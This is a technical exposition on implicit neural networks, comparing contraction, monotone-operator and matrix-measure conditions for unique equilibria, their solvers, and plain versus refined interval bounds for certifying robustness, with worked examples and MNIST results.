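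El Ghaoui and colleagues use the weaker condition ρ(|W|) < 1, which also governs the convergence of boxes in a linear network. Their proof compares two states z and y coordinate by coordinate. After one update, their difference is at most |W||z − y|, and after k updates it is at most |W|ᵏ|z − y|, which tends to zero. If y is the state that follows z, this bounds the change at each step. These changes have a finite sum, so the states converge, and their limit solves the equation. The solution is unique because an update leaves a solution unchanged, so the difference between two solutions can tend to zero only if it is already zero.

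The proof also covers the simplest solver, plain iteration:

z ← σ(Wz + c)

The condition ρ(|W|) < 1 holds exactly when there are positive scaling factors ηᵢ, one per neuron, for which the sum over j of |Wᵢⱼ|ηⱼ/ηᵢ is below 1 in every row i. This is equivalent to contraction in a maximum norm that divides neuron i's value by ηᵢ. With ReLU, the weights can be rescaled by these factors so that every row sum of |W| is below 1 and the network's outputs stay the same. El Ghaoui and colleagues can therefore train with this row-sum constraint, which is convex, without excluding any input-output function that the original condition allows.

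*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) still relies on contraction, using the condition ρ(|W|) < 1 to ensure that a neural controller responds to each measurement with a single action. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) uses contraction in a more elaborate image model, with hyperparameters that set how strongly the update contracts.

The contraction condition excludes many well-posed matrices. For example, a single ReLU neuron with feedback weight −5 always has one solution, but it fails the condition because |−5| is above 1. Negative feedback makes plain iteration overshoot, but it does not create extra solutions.

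### The monotone-operator condition

Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, allow negative feedback of any strength. They require that for some m > 0 and every vector d,

d·(I − W)d ≥ m‖d‖²

The left side depends only on the symmetric part of I − W, which is the average of I − W and its transpose. The condition therefore means that the smallest eigenvalue of this symmetric part is at least m. For one neuron with weight a, the condition is a ≤ 1 − m, so a can be arbitrarily negative.

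*Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2020) gives a short proof of uniqueness. Suppose two solutions differ by d. Then the inputs to the activations differ by v = Wd, and dᵢ = θᵢvᵢ. Since θᵢ is at most 1, dᵢvᵢ = θᵢvᵢ² is at least θᵢ²vᵢ² = dᵢ². Summing over the neurons gives d·Wd ≥ ‖d‖². But the condition gives d·Wd ≤ (1 − m)‖d‖², so d must be zero. A solution exists because the solver described below converges.

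Ordinary training would soon break the condition. Winston and Kolter note that many layers satisfy it when training starts, but that W normally drifts out of the permitted set later. They therefore build the condition into the weights:

W = (1 − m)I − PᵀP + Q − Qᵀ

Here P and Q are square matrices that training can adjust freely. Averaging W with its transpose cancels Q − Qᵀ, so the symmetric part of I − W is mI + PᵀP. Its eigenvalues are at least m because PᵀP has no negative eigenvalues. Conversely, every permitted W has this form. If S is the symmetric part of W, then (1 − m)I − S has no negative eigenvalues, so it factors as PᵀP, and Q can be (W − S)/2. A network with weights of this form is called a monotone operator equilibrium network, or monDEQ.

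The solution stays unique when W changes by ΔW, as long as ‖ΔW‖ < m, because the change lowers the smallest eigenvalue by at most ‖ΔW‖. Li, Leong and Chaffey (2026), in *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks*, tested this by rounding the weights of a trained digit classifier with m = 0.227. The solver diverged with three- and four-bit weights and converged with five bits or more. The condition m > 0 is sufficient for well-posedness but not necessary, although the paper describes it as necessary. If W has rows (0, 10) and (0, 0), the smallest eigenvalue is −4, yet the solution is unique because one can compute the second neuron first and then the first, as in any feedforward network.

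### Two solvers for monDEQs

Let F(z) = (I − W)z − c be the amount by which z exceeds the activation's input, Wz + c. With ReLU, z solves the equilibrium equation if every positive neuron has Fᵢ = 0 and every neuron at zero has Fᵢ ≥ 0. Solvers from monotone operator theory are called splitting methods because they handle F and the activation in separate steps.

Forward-backward splitting repeats two steps with a step size α:

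1. Compute v = z − αF(z), which equals (1 − α)z + α(Wz + c).
2. Replace z with ReLU(v).

With α = 1, this is plain iteration. For other activations, step 2 uses the proximal operator, which maps each vᵢ to the number s that minimises ½(s − vᵢ)² + αf(s). The function f is convex and chosen so that the result is σ(vᵢ) when α = 1. Revay and colleagues prove that such an f exists for every nondecreasing activation with slope at most 1.

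The method converges if α is below 2m/L², where L = ‖I − W‖ in the Euclidean norm. To see why, take two states with difference d. Step 1 changes the squared distance to

‖d‖² − 2α d·(I − W)d + α²‖(I − W)d‖² ≤ (1 − 2αm + α²L²)‖d‖²

and step 2 cannot increase it. The factor in brackets is below 1 exactly when 0 < α < 2m/L². The iteration is then a contraction, so it has a fixed point, which is the solution whose existence was still to be shown. The best step size by this bound is m/L².

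Peaceman-Rachford splitting takes larger steps, but it has to solve a linear system that contains W. It starts from z = u = 0 and computes V = (I + α(I − W))⁻¹ once. Each iteration then has four steps:

1. p = 2z − u
2. q = V(p + αc)
3. u ← 2q − p
4. z ← ReLU(u), or the proximal operator for another activation

Peaceman-Rachford splitting converges for every α > 0. Li and colleagues quote an error reduction factor of √(1 − 4αm/(1 + αL)²) per iteration, which is smallest at α = 1/L, where it equals √(1 − m/L). The corresponding best factor for forward-backward splitting is √(1 − m²/L²). If m/L is 0.1, these worst-case factors imply that reducing the error tenfold takes about 44 iterations with Peaceman-Rachford and about 460 with forward-backward.

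Winston and Kolter saw the same pattern in a large monDEQ trained on CIFAR-10. Forward-backward splitting failed to converge for α above 0.125, and Peaceman-Rachford with a well-chosen α was much faster. The matrix inverse in Peaceman-Rachford takes on the order of n³ operations for n neurons, but it can be reused for all iterations and images until the weights change. For convolutional layers, the fast Fourier transform makes the inversion practical, though each iteration is still two to three times slower than an ordinary convolution. L grew during training, so the solver needed more and more iterations.

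The choice of solver mattered as much as the condition on W. When Winston and Kolter used Broyden's method, training diverged within a few epochs, both with unrestricted weights and with weights in monDEQ form. With Peaceman-Rachford, a monDEQ with a million parameters reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They compared it with neural ODEs, the other implicit models with a guaranteed unique solution. The best neural ODE with a similar number of parameters reached 73.4% before its training diverged.

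### The matrix-measure condition

Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, derive a similar condition for the maximum norm, whose balls are boxes. They use the matrix measure

μ(W) = lim (‖I + hW‖ − 1)/h as h falls to 0

which is the rate at which the norm of I + hW starts to grow. For the Euclidean norm, μ(W) is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of W, so Winston and Kolter's condition is μ₂(W) ≤ 1 − m. For the maximum norm,

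μ∞(W) = max over i of (Wᵢᵢ + the sum over j ≠ i of |Wᵢⱼ|)

This is the largest row sum of |W|, but with the signs of the diagonal entries kept, because 1 + hWᵢᵢ is positive for small h whatever the sign of Wᵢᵢ. With scaling factors, |Wᵢⱼ| becomes |Wᵢⱼ|ηⱼ/ηᵢ.

Jafarpour and colleagues prove that W is well-posed if μ∞(W) < 1 for some choice of scaling factors. In other words, the total strength of the connections into each neuron from the others must be less than 1 plus the strength of the neuron's inhibition of itself. The proof uses the damped iteration

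z ← (1 − α)z + α σ(Wz + c)

which has the same fixed points as plain iteration. Suppose two states differ by d, and take all ηᵢ = 1 for simplicity. After one step, neuron i differs by

(1 − α + αθᵢWᵢᵢ)dᵢ + αθᵢ (the sum over j ≠ i of Wᵢⱼdⱼ)

Let a be the size of the most negative diagonal entry of W, or 0 if no diagonal entry is negative. If α is at most 1/(1 + a), the first bracket cannot be negative, so a negative Wᵢᵢ reduces the difference instead of flipping its sign. The new difference is at most 1 − α + αθᵢμ∞(W) times the largest |dⱼ|. Since θᵢ lies between 0 and 1, this factor never exceeds 1 − α(1 − max(0, μ∞(W))), which is below 1. The damped iteration is therefore a contraction, so the layer has exactly one solution.

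Their networks are called NEMON, for non-Euclidean monotone operator network. To keep μ∞(W) at or below a chosen γ < 1 during training, they start from an arbitrary matrix T. From each diagonal entry, they subtract the sum of the absolute values in its row, then add γ. This construction can produce every W that satisfies the bound.

### An example where plain iteration fails

Let W have rows (−4, −1) and (1, −4). The symmetric part of I − W is 5I, so m = 5, and μ∞(W) = −4 + 1 = −3. Both conditions hold easily, but ρ(|W|) is 5. Without an activation, plain iteration would multiply the distance to the solution by √17 ≈ 4.1 at every step and diverge. ReLU keeps the states bounded, but they may not converge. For c = (1, 1), the only solution is (2/13, 3/13) ≈ (0.1538, 0.2308), but plain iteration from zero alternates between (0, 0) and (1, 1).

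Damped iteration allows α to be at most 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, while forward-backward splitting allows any α below 2·5/26 ≈ 0.38. If both methods start from the same state with α = 0.2, they produce identical states in this example because the argument of ReLU never becomes negative.

| Step | Plain iteration | Damped, α = 0.2 | Peaceman-Rachford, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0.2000, 0.2000) | (0.1782, 0.2178) |
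| 2 | (0, 0) | (0.1600, 0.2400) | (0.1549, 0.2333) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (0.1520, 0.2320) | (0.1536, 0.2308) |
| 4 | (0, 0) | (0.1536, 0.2304) | (0.1538, 0.2307) |

Near the solution, the error of the damped iteration shrinks by a factor of 0.2 per step, although the proof only guarantees a factor of at most 0.8. *Non-Euclidean Monotone Operator Theory and Applications* (2023) proves that both splitting methods also converge under the matrix-measure condition, with tighter guaranteed factors when μ∞(W) is negative. For this W and α = 0.2, those factors are 0.2 for forward-backward splitting and 0.11 for Peaceman-Rachford.

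Which solver takes less time depends on the network. Jafarpour and colleagues trained three kinds of 100-neuron network on MNIST, one for each condition.

| Condition | Solver | Iterations per forward pass | Seconds per epoch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row sums of \|W\| at most 0.95 | plain | 10 | 5.8 | 97.21% |
| m at least 0.05 (monDEQ) | Peaceman-Rachford | 17 | 9.5 | 97.62% |
| μ∞(W) at most 0.95 (NEMON) | damped | 12 | 9.8 | 97.72% |

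The looser conditions gave slightly better accuracy, but the difference between monDEQ and NEMON is too small to show that either is more accurate. With convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, monDEQ needed fewer iterations than NEMON (5 compared with 10) but took longer per epoch (102 seconds compared with 75).

### Which weights each condition admits

Every W with ρ(|W|) < 1 satisfies the matrix-measure condition, because replacing the absolute value of a diagonal entry with its signed value cannot raise the row's total. Matrices with arbitrarily strong self-inhibition can also satisfy it. The condition does not account for the signs of connections between different neurons, where the monotone condition can be more permissive.

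Let W have rows (0, 2) and (−2, 0), so the second neuron excites the first and the first inhibits the second. The two effects cancel in d·Wd, which is zero for every d, so the monotone condition holds with m = 1. The matrix measure is 2, and scaling factors cannot lower it, because they multiply one row's total by some number and divide the other's by the same number.

Without scaling factors, a matrix can also fail the monotone condition and pass the matrix-measure one. For example, if W has rows (−9, 9.5) and (0, 0), then μ∞(W) is 0.5 but the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of I − W is about −1.04. Revay and colleagues fix this by giving the monotone condition its own scaling factors. They require a diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries for which the symmetric part of Λ(I − W) has only positive eigenvalues. The uniqueness proof still works if one weights the sum over neurons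 by the entries of Λ, and forward-backward splitting converges in the norm with the same weights.

When all scaling factors can be chosen freely, the conditions are nested. Every W with ρ(|W|) < 1 satisfies the matrix-measure condition. Every W that satisfies the matrix-measure condition also satisfies the scaled monotone condition, by a standard theorem on matrices with no positive off-diagonal entries. The table compares the conditions without scaling factors.

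| Rows of W | ρ(\|W\|) | Largest m | μ∞(W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.1), (0.1, 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| (−4, −1), (1, −4) | 5 | 5 | −3 |
| (0, 2), (−2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (−9, 9.5), (0, 0) | 9 | −1.04 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, −3), (−3, 0, 0), (0, −3, 0) | 3 | −0.5 | 3 |

The first matrix comes from the small equilibrium network of Müller and colleagues and satisfies every condition. The last satisfies none of them, with or without scaling factors, but is still well-posed for ReLU.

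For ReLU, there is an exact criterion for having a single solution. *Stability Analysis of Complementarity Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) rewrites ReLU networks as linear complementarity problems. For an equilibrium layer, the problem is to find a vector z ≥ 0 with F(z) ≥ 0 and, for each neuron, either zᵢ = 0 or Fᵢ = 0. By a classical theorem, it has exactly one solution for every c if and only if I − W is a P-matrix, which means that I − W and every smaller matrix obtained by deleting some neurons' rows and the matching columns have positive determinants. For two neurons, this criterion is equivalent to the scaled monotone condition. For n neurons there are 2ⁿ − 1 determinants, far too many to check in a network of realistic size.

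In the three-neuron matrix, each neuron inhibits the next around a ring. The determinants are 1 for every single neuron and every pair, and 28 for all three, so the solution is always unique. For c = (1, 1, 1), it is 0.25 in every neuron. But near this point, plain iteration, damped iteration and both splitting methods amplify small differences between the neurons at any step size, so they move away from the solution. The three sufficient conditions exclude some well-posed networks, but each condition comes with a solver that provably finds the solution.

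## When interval bounds on an equilibrium layer converge

Certifying an equilibrium layer over a box of inputs requires bounds on all the solutions those inputs can produce. The method that takes the least computation is to hold the input box fixed and apply the box rule repeatedly until the bounds on the state stop changing. Even when the layer is well-posed, meaning it has exactly one solution for every input, these bounds may never converge, or they may converge to a box too wide to be useful for certification.

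### Both bounds as one larger network

Let c_l and c_u be the lower and upper bounds that the box rule gives for c = Ux + b. The rule leaves a state box with lower bounds l and upper bounds u unchanged if

l = σ(W⁺l + W⁻u + c_l)

u = σ(W⁻l + W⁺u + c_u)

Together, these equations describe an equilibrium layer of twice the size, whose state is l stacked on top of u. This is the embedded network. Its weight matrix has four blocks,

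M = (W⁺ W⁻; W⁻ W⁺)

where the semicolon starts the second row of blocks. Solving for both bounds takes about as much computing as two forward passes through the original layer.

Ordinary IBP is a special case. When a feedforward network is written as an equilibrium equation, one can solve the embedded network by substitution, one layer at a time. Davydov, Jafarpour and colleagues (2022) prove in *Comparative Analysis of Interval Reachability for Robust Implicit and Feedforward Neural Networks* that the solution is exactly the IBP box. Layer-by-layer substitution does not work for networks with loops.

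The eigenvalues of M are easier to find if the box is described by its centre p = (l + u)/2 and radius r = (u − l)/2. Multiplying the stacked vector by M turns l into W⁺l + W⁻u and u into W⁻l + W⁺u. Half the sum of the new bounds is (W⁺ + W⁻)p = Wp, and half their difference is (W⁺ − W⁻)r = |W|r. M therefore acts separately on the centre, as W, and on the radius, as |W|. Changing coordinates does not alter eigenvalues, so the 2n eigenvalues of M are the n eigenvalues of W together with the n eigenvalues of |W|.

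In Revol's digital filter, for example, the embedded matrix has eigenvalues 0.9 ± 0.3i, which make the centre converge. Its other eigenvalues are −0.41 and 2.21, and the 2.21 makes the radius grow without bound. An activation couples the centre and the radius, because ReLU moves the centre of any interval it clips, but it cannot widen the interval.

### Convergence when ρ(|W|) is below 1

If ρ(|W|) < 1, plain iteration of a layer converges to a single solution. The embedded network is also an equilibrium layer, so the same condition applies with M in place of W. |M| has blocks W⁺ and −W⁻ where M has W⁺ and W⁻, and the same change of coordinates shows that its eigenvalues are again those of |W| and W. The larger of the two spectral radii is ρ(|W|), so ρ(|M|) = ρ(|W|). If this is below 1, the embedded network has exactly one solution (l*, u*), and repeating the box rule converges to it from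 any starting point.

The box from l* to u* contains the equilibrium of every allowed input. Let x be any allowed input and z its equilibrium, and suppose the iteration starts from the box that contains only z. The box rule is sound, so the next box contains σ(Wz + Ux + b), which equals z. By induction, z lies in every later box and therefore in the limit. The limit is the same from every starting box, so it is the box from l* to u*.

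Davydov and colleagues prove the same result by measuring distance in a scaled maximum norm. They take the scaling factors from the eigenvector of |W| with eigenvalue ρ(|W|), which makes the box rule a contraction with factor ρ(|W|). This requires an eigenvector with only positive entries. When |W| has none, other scaling factors give a contraction that is only slightly slower.

For ReLU, the condition cannot be relaxed without losing uniqueness for some inputs. Suppose that the layer itself has exactly one solution for every c, so I − W is a P-matrix. From the eigenvalues of M it follows that

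det(I − M) = det(I − W) · det(I − |W|)

and this also holds for any subset of neurons, taken with both of their bounds. If ρ(|W|) is 1 or more, a standard theorem on matrices without positive off-diagonal entries gives a subset for which det(I − |W|) is zero or negative. For that subset det(I − W) is positive, so the product is not. Then I − M is not a P-matrix, and for some choice of the constants c_l and c_u the interval equations have no solution or several. The box rule may still settle for other constants, as it did for the earlier ReLU network with rows (0.9, −0.81) and (1, −0.9), where ρ(|W|) is 1.8.

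### Keeping a neuron's own bound

Take a single ReLU neuron with feedback weight −5 and let c lie between 0.9 and 1.1. Its equilibrium is c/6, so the true range is [0.150, 0.183]. The interval equations are

l = ReLU(0.9 − 5u)

u = ReLU(1.1 − 5l)

and their only solution with l ≤ u is [0, 1.1]. The lower bound pairs the neuron's lowest output with its own highest value, although at an equilibrium these are the same number. If one uses l on both sides of the lower equation and u on both sides of the upper one, the solutions are 0.9/6 and 1.1/6, which is the exact range.

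Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks*, apply this correction to whole layers. They split W into two parts. Let K keep the positive entries and the whole diagonal, whatever its signs, and let S contain the negative entries off the diagonal, so that W = K + S. The refined equations are

l = σ(Kl + Su + c_l)

u = σ(Sl + Ku + c_u)

These equations differ from the plain ones only where W has a negative diagonal entry. Such an entry multiplies the neuron's own lower bound in the equation for l and its own upper bound in the equation for u. The entries in S still swap the bounds, because they connect different neurons, which may reach opposite ends of their ranges.

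The idea comes from the theory of mixed monotone systems. A map f is mixed monotone if there is a function d(z, y) that equals f(z) when y = z, never decreases when an entry of z rises, and never increases when an entry of y rises. Over a box with lower corner l and upper corner u, d(l, u) is then a lower bound on f, and d(u, l) is an upper bound. For a system that changes continuously in time, a weaker requirement is enough. The bounds on the rate of change of coordinate i need only compare states with the same value of that coordinate, because a trajectory can cross the box's lower face in coordinate i only when zᵢ = lᵢ. Every map whose rate of change is locally bounded has a suitable d, but a formula for it is usually hard to find. For an equilibrium layer, Jafarpour and colleagues give one directly, σ(Kz + Sy + c).

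The equilibria of the continuous-time system dz/dt = −z + σ(Wz + c) are exactly the layer's solutions. Discretizing the system with small Euler steps of length α gives the damped iteration.

### Why damping keeps the bounds in order

Without damping, the refined rule can put the lower bound above the upper one. For the neuron with weight −5, starting from [0, 1], the new lower bound is ReLU(0.9 − 0) = 0.9 and the new upper bound is ReLU(1.1 − 5) = 0.

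Now apply one damped step to coordinate i of a state z:

(1 − α)zᵢ + α σ(Wᵢᵢzᵢ + terms from the other neurons + cᵢ)

The value zᵢ occurs twice. If Wᵢᵢ is negative and zᵢ rises by δ, the first term rises by (1 − α)δ and the second falls by at most α|Wᵢᵢ|δ. The whole expression cannot fall as long as 1 − α ≥ α|Wᵢᵢ|. The earlier limit α ≤ 1/(1 + a), where a is the size of the most negative diagonal entry (or 0), ensures this for every neuron. Under this limit the expression is smallest when both occurrences of zᵢ equal lᵢ, and largest when both equal uᵢ. This gives the refined damped iteration:

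l ← (1 − α)l + α σ(Kl + Su + c_l)

u ← (1 − α)u + α σ(Sl + Ku + c_u)

Plain interval arithmetic would treat the two occurrences of zᵢ as unrelated, which is the dependency problem. The refined step removes this loss.

For the neuron with weight −5, the largest allowed α is 1/6. Starting again from [0, 1], the lower bound reaches 0.15 in one step and stays there. The upper bound falls to 5/6 of its previous value at each step while its ReLU is inactive, and reaches 1.1/6 at the tenth step.

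To check the order for a whole layer, let z be a state inside the box. Let Θ be the diagonal matrix of the factors, between 0 and 1, by which the activations scale the differences between the lower bound's arguments and the state's. After one step, the difference between the lower bound and the state is

((1 − α)I + αΘK)(l − z) + αΘS(u − z) + αΘ(c_l − c)

The matrix in front of l − z has no negative entries, because its off-diagonal entries come from the positive weights in K and the limit on α keeps its diagonal nonnegative. Since l − z has no positive entries, neither does the product. The matrix S has no positive entries and u − z has no negative ones, so the middle term has no positive entries. Since c_l also never exceeds c, the new lower bound is at or below the new state. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that the new upper bound is at or above the new state.

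### The refined convergence theorem

Jafarpour and colleagues prove that this iteration converges whenever μ∞(W) is below 1 for some choice of scaling factors. The limit (l*, u*) is the only solution of the refined equations and does not depend on the starting point or on α. The box between l* and u* contains the layer's solution for every allowed input.

Existence and uniqueness follow from applying the earlier result on damped iteration to the embedded network with blocks (K S; S K). Each row of this matrix has Wᵢᵢ on the diagonal, and the absolute values of its other entries have the same sum as those of the off-diagonal entries in row i of W. Its matrix measure therefore equals μ∞(W), and the condition that makes the original layer well-posed also makes the refined embedded network well-posed. In the plain matrix M, a negative Wᵢᵢ sits in an off-diagonal block and contributes its absolute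 value. The matrix measure of M is the largest row sum of |W|, so negative diagonal entries no longer lower it.

One linear system is enough to check the condition for a given W. The matrix K − S has the signed diagonal of W and the absolute values of its other entries. Solve

(I − K + S)η = 𝟏

If all entries of η are positive, they are suitable scaling factors, because dividing row i by ηᵢ gives a scaled total of 1 − 1/ηᵢ. If some entry is zero or negative, or the system has no solution, no suitable scaling factors exist. The determinant argument also holds for ReLU, with K − S in place of |W|. If a layer has one solution for every c, its refined equations have one solution for every choice of constants exactly when suitable scaling factors exist.

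The guaranteed contraction factor is the same as for the damped iteration of the layer itself,

1 − α(1 − max(0, μ∞(W)))

so computing the bounds needs no more iterations than computing the output, at least as far as the guarantee goes. The factor is smallest at α = 1/(1 + a). With μ∞(W) = 0.95 and no negative diagonal entries, the factor is 0.95 and a tenfold reduction of the error takes up to 45 steps. Strong self-inhibition also slows the guarantee, because it forces a small α.

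These factors rely on special properties of the maximum norm. Jafarpour and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem for arbitrary norms in the paper that introduced NEMON, but this theorem permits only much smaller steps. For a ReLU layer with a = 4, row sums of |W| equal to 5 and μ∞(W) below zero, it allows α up to 1/42 and guarantees a factor of about 0.994 at best, while the maximum-norm theorem allows α = 1/5 and guarantees 0.8.

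When ρ(|W|) is below 1, both kinds of bounds exist, and Davydov and colleagues prove that the refined ones are never looser. This can be seen by starting the refined damped iteration from the plain limit. When computing the lower bound, the refined rule multiplies each negative diagonal entry by lᵢ instead of the larger uᵢ, so the lower bounds rise or stay the same. Similarly, the upper bounds fall or stay the same. Shrinking the box at one step never enlarges it at the next, so the bounds keep tightening until they reach the refined limit. If W has no negative diagonal entries, the two rules are identical.

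In practice one stops after finitely many steps, before the bounds have fully converged. If the starting box contains the equilibria of all allowed inputs, so does every later box, and one can stop at any time. A suitable starting box is the equilibrium for the unperturbed input, widened by the distance that the matrix measure allows any equilibrium to move. With all scaling factors equal to 1, this distance is

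‖U‖ε / (1 − max(0, μ∞(W)))

where ‖U‖ is the largest row sum of |U|. From any other start, one has to add the remaining error to the bounds. If the contraction factor is q, this error is at most q/(1 − q) times the last change.

### A network with strong self-inhibition

Let W again have rows (−4, −1) and (1, −4), let U have rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and let b be zero. The input is (0.2, 0.5), and each coordinate may move by 0.05. The constants then lie in [0.6, 0.8] for the first neuron and [0.2, 0.4] for the second. The condition for plain bounds fails because ρ(|W|) is 5, but the refined bounds converge with α = 0.2 because μ∞(W) is −3.

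The table shows both iterations with ReLU, starting from zero.

| Step | Plain, neuron 1 | Plain, neuron 2 | Refined, neuron 1 | Refined, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.6, 0.8] | [0.2, 0.4] | [0.120, 0.160] | [0.040, 0.080] |
| 2 | [0, 0] | [0, 0.4] | [0.104, 0.152] | [0.064, 0.112] |
| 3 | [0.2, 0.8] | [0, 0.4] | [0.098, 0.147] | [0.061, 0.110] |
| 4 | [0, 0] | [0, 1.2] | [0.098, 0.148] | [0.060, 0.109] |
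| 5 | [0, 0.8] | [0, 0.4] | [0.098, 0.148] | [0.060, 0.110] |
| 6 | [0, 0.8] | [0, 1.2] | [0.098, 0.148] | [0.060, 0.110] |

The plain box stops changing at step 6, at [0, 0.8] × [0, 1.2]. It is sound because the update maps the box into itself for every allowed input. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the box therefore contains a solution for each input, and that solution is unique. But the box is nearly useless, since it allows each neuron to be anywhere between inactive and the value it would take with no inhibition from either neuron.

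The refined box has centre (0.123, 0.085) and radius 0.025 in both coordinates. One can find the exact range by solving the linear system, since both ReLUs stay active for all allowed inputs:

z = (I − W)⁻¹Ux

The matrix (I − W)⁻¹U has rows (6, 4)/26 and (−4, 6)/26. In each row the absolute values sum to 10/26, so the exact radius is 0.05 × 10/26 ≈ 0.0192. If the two constants could vary independently, the radius would be 0.1 × 6/26 ≈ 0.0231. So about two thirds of the refined method's slack comes from ignoring that both neurons receive the same x, and the rest comes from treating the neurons' outputs as independent.

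The first rows of the table also show why the starting box matters. The first neuron's lowest equilibrium value is 0.1038. Neither of the refined boxes at steps 1 and 2 contains it, though the second misses by only about 0.0002, so a certificate computed from either would be invalid. Starting from the equilibrium (0.123, 0.085) widened by 0.1 avoids this, because here ‖U‖ε is 0.1 and μ∞(W) is negative.

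This layer is the small equilibrium network of Müller and colleagues in another form. They iterate one forward-backward step with α = 0.1, whose weight matrix 0.9I + 0.1W has rows (0.5, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.5). The equilibria are the same, but the spectral radius of the entrywise absolute weight matrix, ρ(|·|), drops from 5 to 0.6, and plain IBP on their update also settles at a radius of 0.025. For any ReLU layer with μ∞(W) below 1, ordinary interval arithmetic gives the refined bounds if one first combines the damping with the weights and keeps α at or below 1/(1 + a). The quality of interval bounds therefore depends on how one writes the equilibrium equation, even though every form has the same solutions.

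### Why the monotone condition is not enough

The monotone-operator condition guarantees that the layer has exactly one solution, but not that its interval bounds converge. For example, the matrix W with rows (0, −2) and (2, 0) describes the earlier pair of neurons in reverse order, where one neuron excites the other and is inhibited by it. The monotone condition therefore holds with m = 1, but ρ(|W|) is 2 and no scaling factors bring μ∞(W) below 1. The diagonal of W is zero, so the refined rule is the same as the plain one.

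Let c be (1, 0.2), with each coordinate free to move by 0.01. The equilibrium without perturbation is (0.12, 0.44), and the exact radius is 0.006 in both coordinates. For ReLU, the interval equations are

l₁ = ReLU(0.99 − 2u₂), l₂ = ReLU(2l₁ + 0.19)

u₁ = ReLU(1.01 − 2l₂), u₂ = ReLU(2u₁ + 0.21)

They have three solutions:

| | l | u |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | (0, 0.19) | (0.63, 1.47) |
| Crossed | (0.13, 0.45) | (0.11, 0.43) |
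| Crossed and wide | (0.57, 1.33) | (0, 0.21) |

The valid solution is sound, by the same fixed-point argument as before, but its radii are 0.315 and 0.64, more than 50 and 100 times the exact value, respectively. Iterating the box rule from [0, 1.01] × [0, 2.23] reaches this solution in three steps. The crossed solutions, in which the lower bounds exceed the upper bounds for both neurons, come from the equation for the radius. If all ReLUs are active and both radii equal r, then r = 2r + 0.01, and the only solution is r = −0.01.

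A root-finder may not find the valid solution. If both bounds start at the unperturbed equilibrium, (0.12, 0.44), which is the natural choice, all ReLUs are active and the equations are locally linear. Newton's method then reaches the crossed solution l = (0.13, 0.45), u = (0.11, 0.43) in one step. These values look plausible because they are close to the true state. Suppose that a certificate depends on z₂ − z₁. Subtracting the supposed upper bound on z₁ from the supposed lower bound on z₂ gives a lower bound of 0.45 − 0.11 = 0.34, but the true difference never exceeds 0.328. A verifier that uses a general solver must therefore check that l ≤ u in every coordinate before using the result.

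With three neurons, a valid solution may not exist. Let W have rows (0, 2, −2), (−2, 0, 2) and (2, −2, 0), and let each cᵢ vary slightly around 1. The monotone condition again holds with m = 1, and for c = (1, 1, 1) the equilibrium is (1, 1, 1), since the excitation and inhibition of each neuron cancel. The box rule does not capture this cancellation. Once the lower bounds have dropped to zero, the inhibitory terms vanish from the equation for the upper bounds, and each step turns an upper bound u into 2u plus about 1. The upper bounds therefore more than double at every step, and no finite box is a fixed point.

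The plain interval equations can also have crossed solutions for a well-posed layer, even when μ∞(W) is far below 1. In the network with strong self-inhibition, one such solution is l = (0.148, 0.110) and u = (0.098, 0.060), which are the refined bounds swapped. Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Training and Verification of Implicit Neural Networks*, warn that μ∞(W) < 1 does not generally make the plain equations well-posed. Using them safely requires a stronger restriction on the weights. Wei and Kolter (2022), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation*, build such a restriction into a monDEQ so that the bounds always exist and are unique. Li, Wang and Lin (2022), in *CerDEQ*, use a version of the norm condition.

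### From state bounds to a certificate

The layer's scores are y = Cz + e for a matrix C and a vector e. Bounding each score separately allows each neuron to take its lowest value in one score and its highest value in another. Jafarpour and colleagues instead bound the differences yᵢ − yⱼ between the correct class i and each other class j, which they call the relative classifier variable. If Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the rows of C for the two classes, the lower bound on the difference is

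(Cᵢ − Cⱼ)⁺l* + (Cᵢ − Cⱼ)⁻u* + eᵢ − eⱼ

If this is positive for every j, no allowed perturbation changes the answer.

For example, let the correct class have score 3z₁ + z₂ and the other class 2z₁ + z₂, with z in the refined box of the self-inhibiting network. The lower bound on the correct score is 3 × 0.098 + 0.060 ≈ 0.354, and the upper bound on the other is 2 × 0.148 + 0.110 ≈ 0.406, so bounding the scores separately doesn't certify robustness. But the difference between the scores is z₁, which is at least 0.098, so the input is certifiably robust.

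Bounding the difference directly is never worse than bounding its two terms separately. For each neuron, separate bounds subtract (|Cᵢₖ| + |Cⱼₖ|)rₖ from the margin, where rₖ is the neuron's radius, while the combined bound subtracts |Cᵢₖ − Cⱼₖ|rₖ. If the two weights have the same sign, the gain is twice the smaller absolute value times rₖ. If they have opposite signs, there is no gain, which is why the technique cannot certify the example of Müller and colleagues, whose margin is z₁ − z₂.

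Gowal and colleagues had already used the same technique for feedforward networks in 2018. Jafarpour and colleagues called the variable "novel" in their 2021 preprint, but only "suitable" in the published version. In a later review, they credited it to a 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues on training verifiably robust networks.

### The comparison on MNIST

Jafarpour and colleagues compared four certificates on one NEMON network with 100 neurons, trained for 15 epochs on MNIST with the constraint μ∞(W) ≤ 0. The Lipschitz certificate uses a constant that bounds how far any score can move per unit of input perturbation. It passes an image if the margin between the correct score and the next highest is more than twice this constant times ε. Each time below is for certifying all 10,000 test images at one radius, averaged over ten trials.

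| Certificate | Seconds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | 2.25 | looser than the refined bounds |
| Plain IBP | 218.10 | no image certified at any radius tested |
| Refined bounds on separate scores | 9.09 | tighter than the Lipschitz certificate |
| Refined bounds on score differences | 11.29 | tightest of the four |

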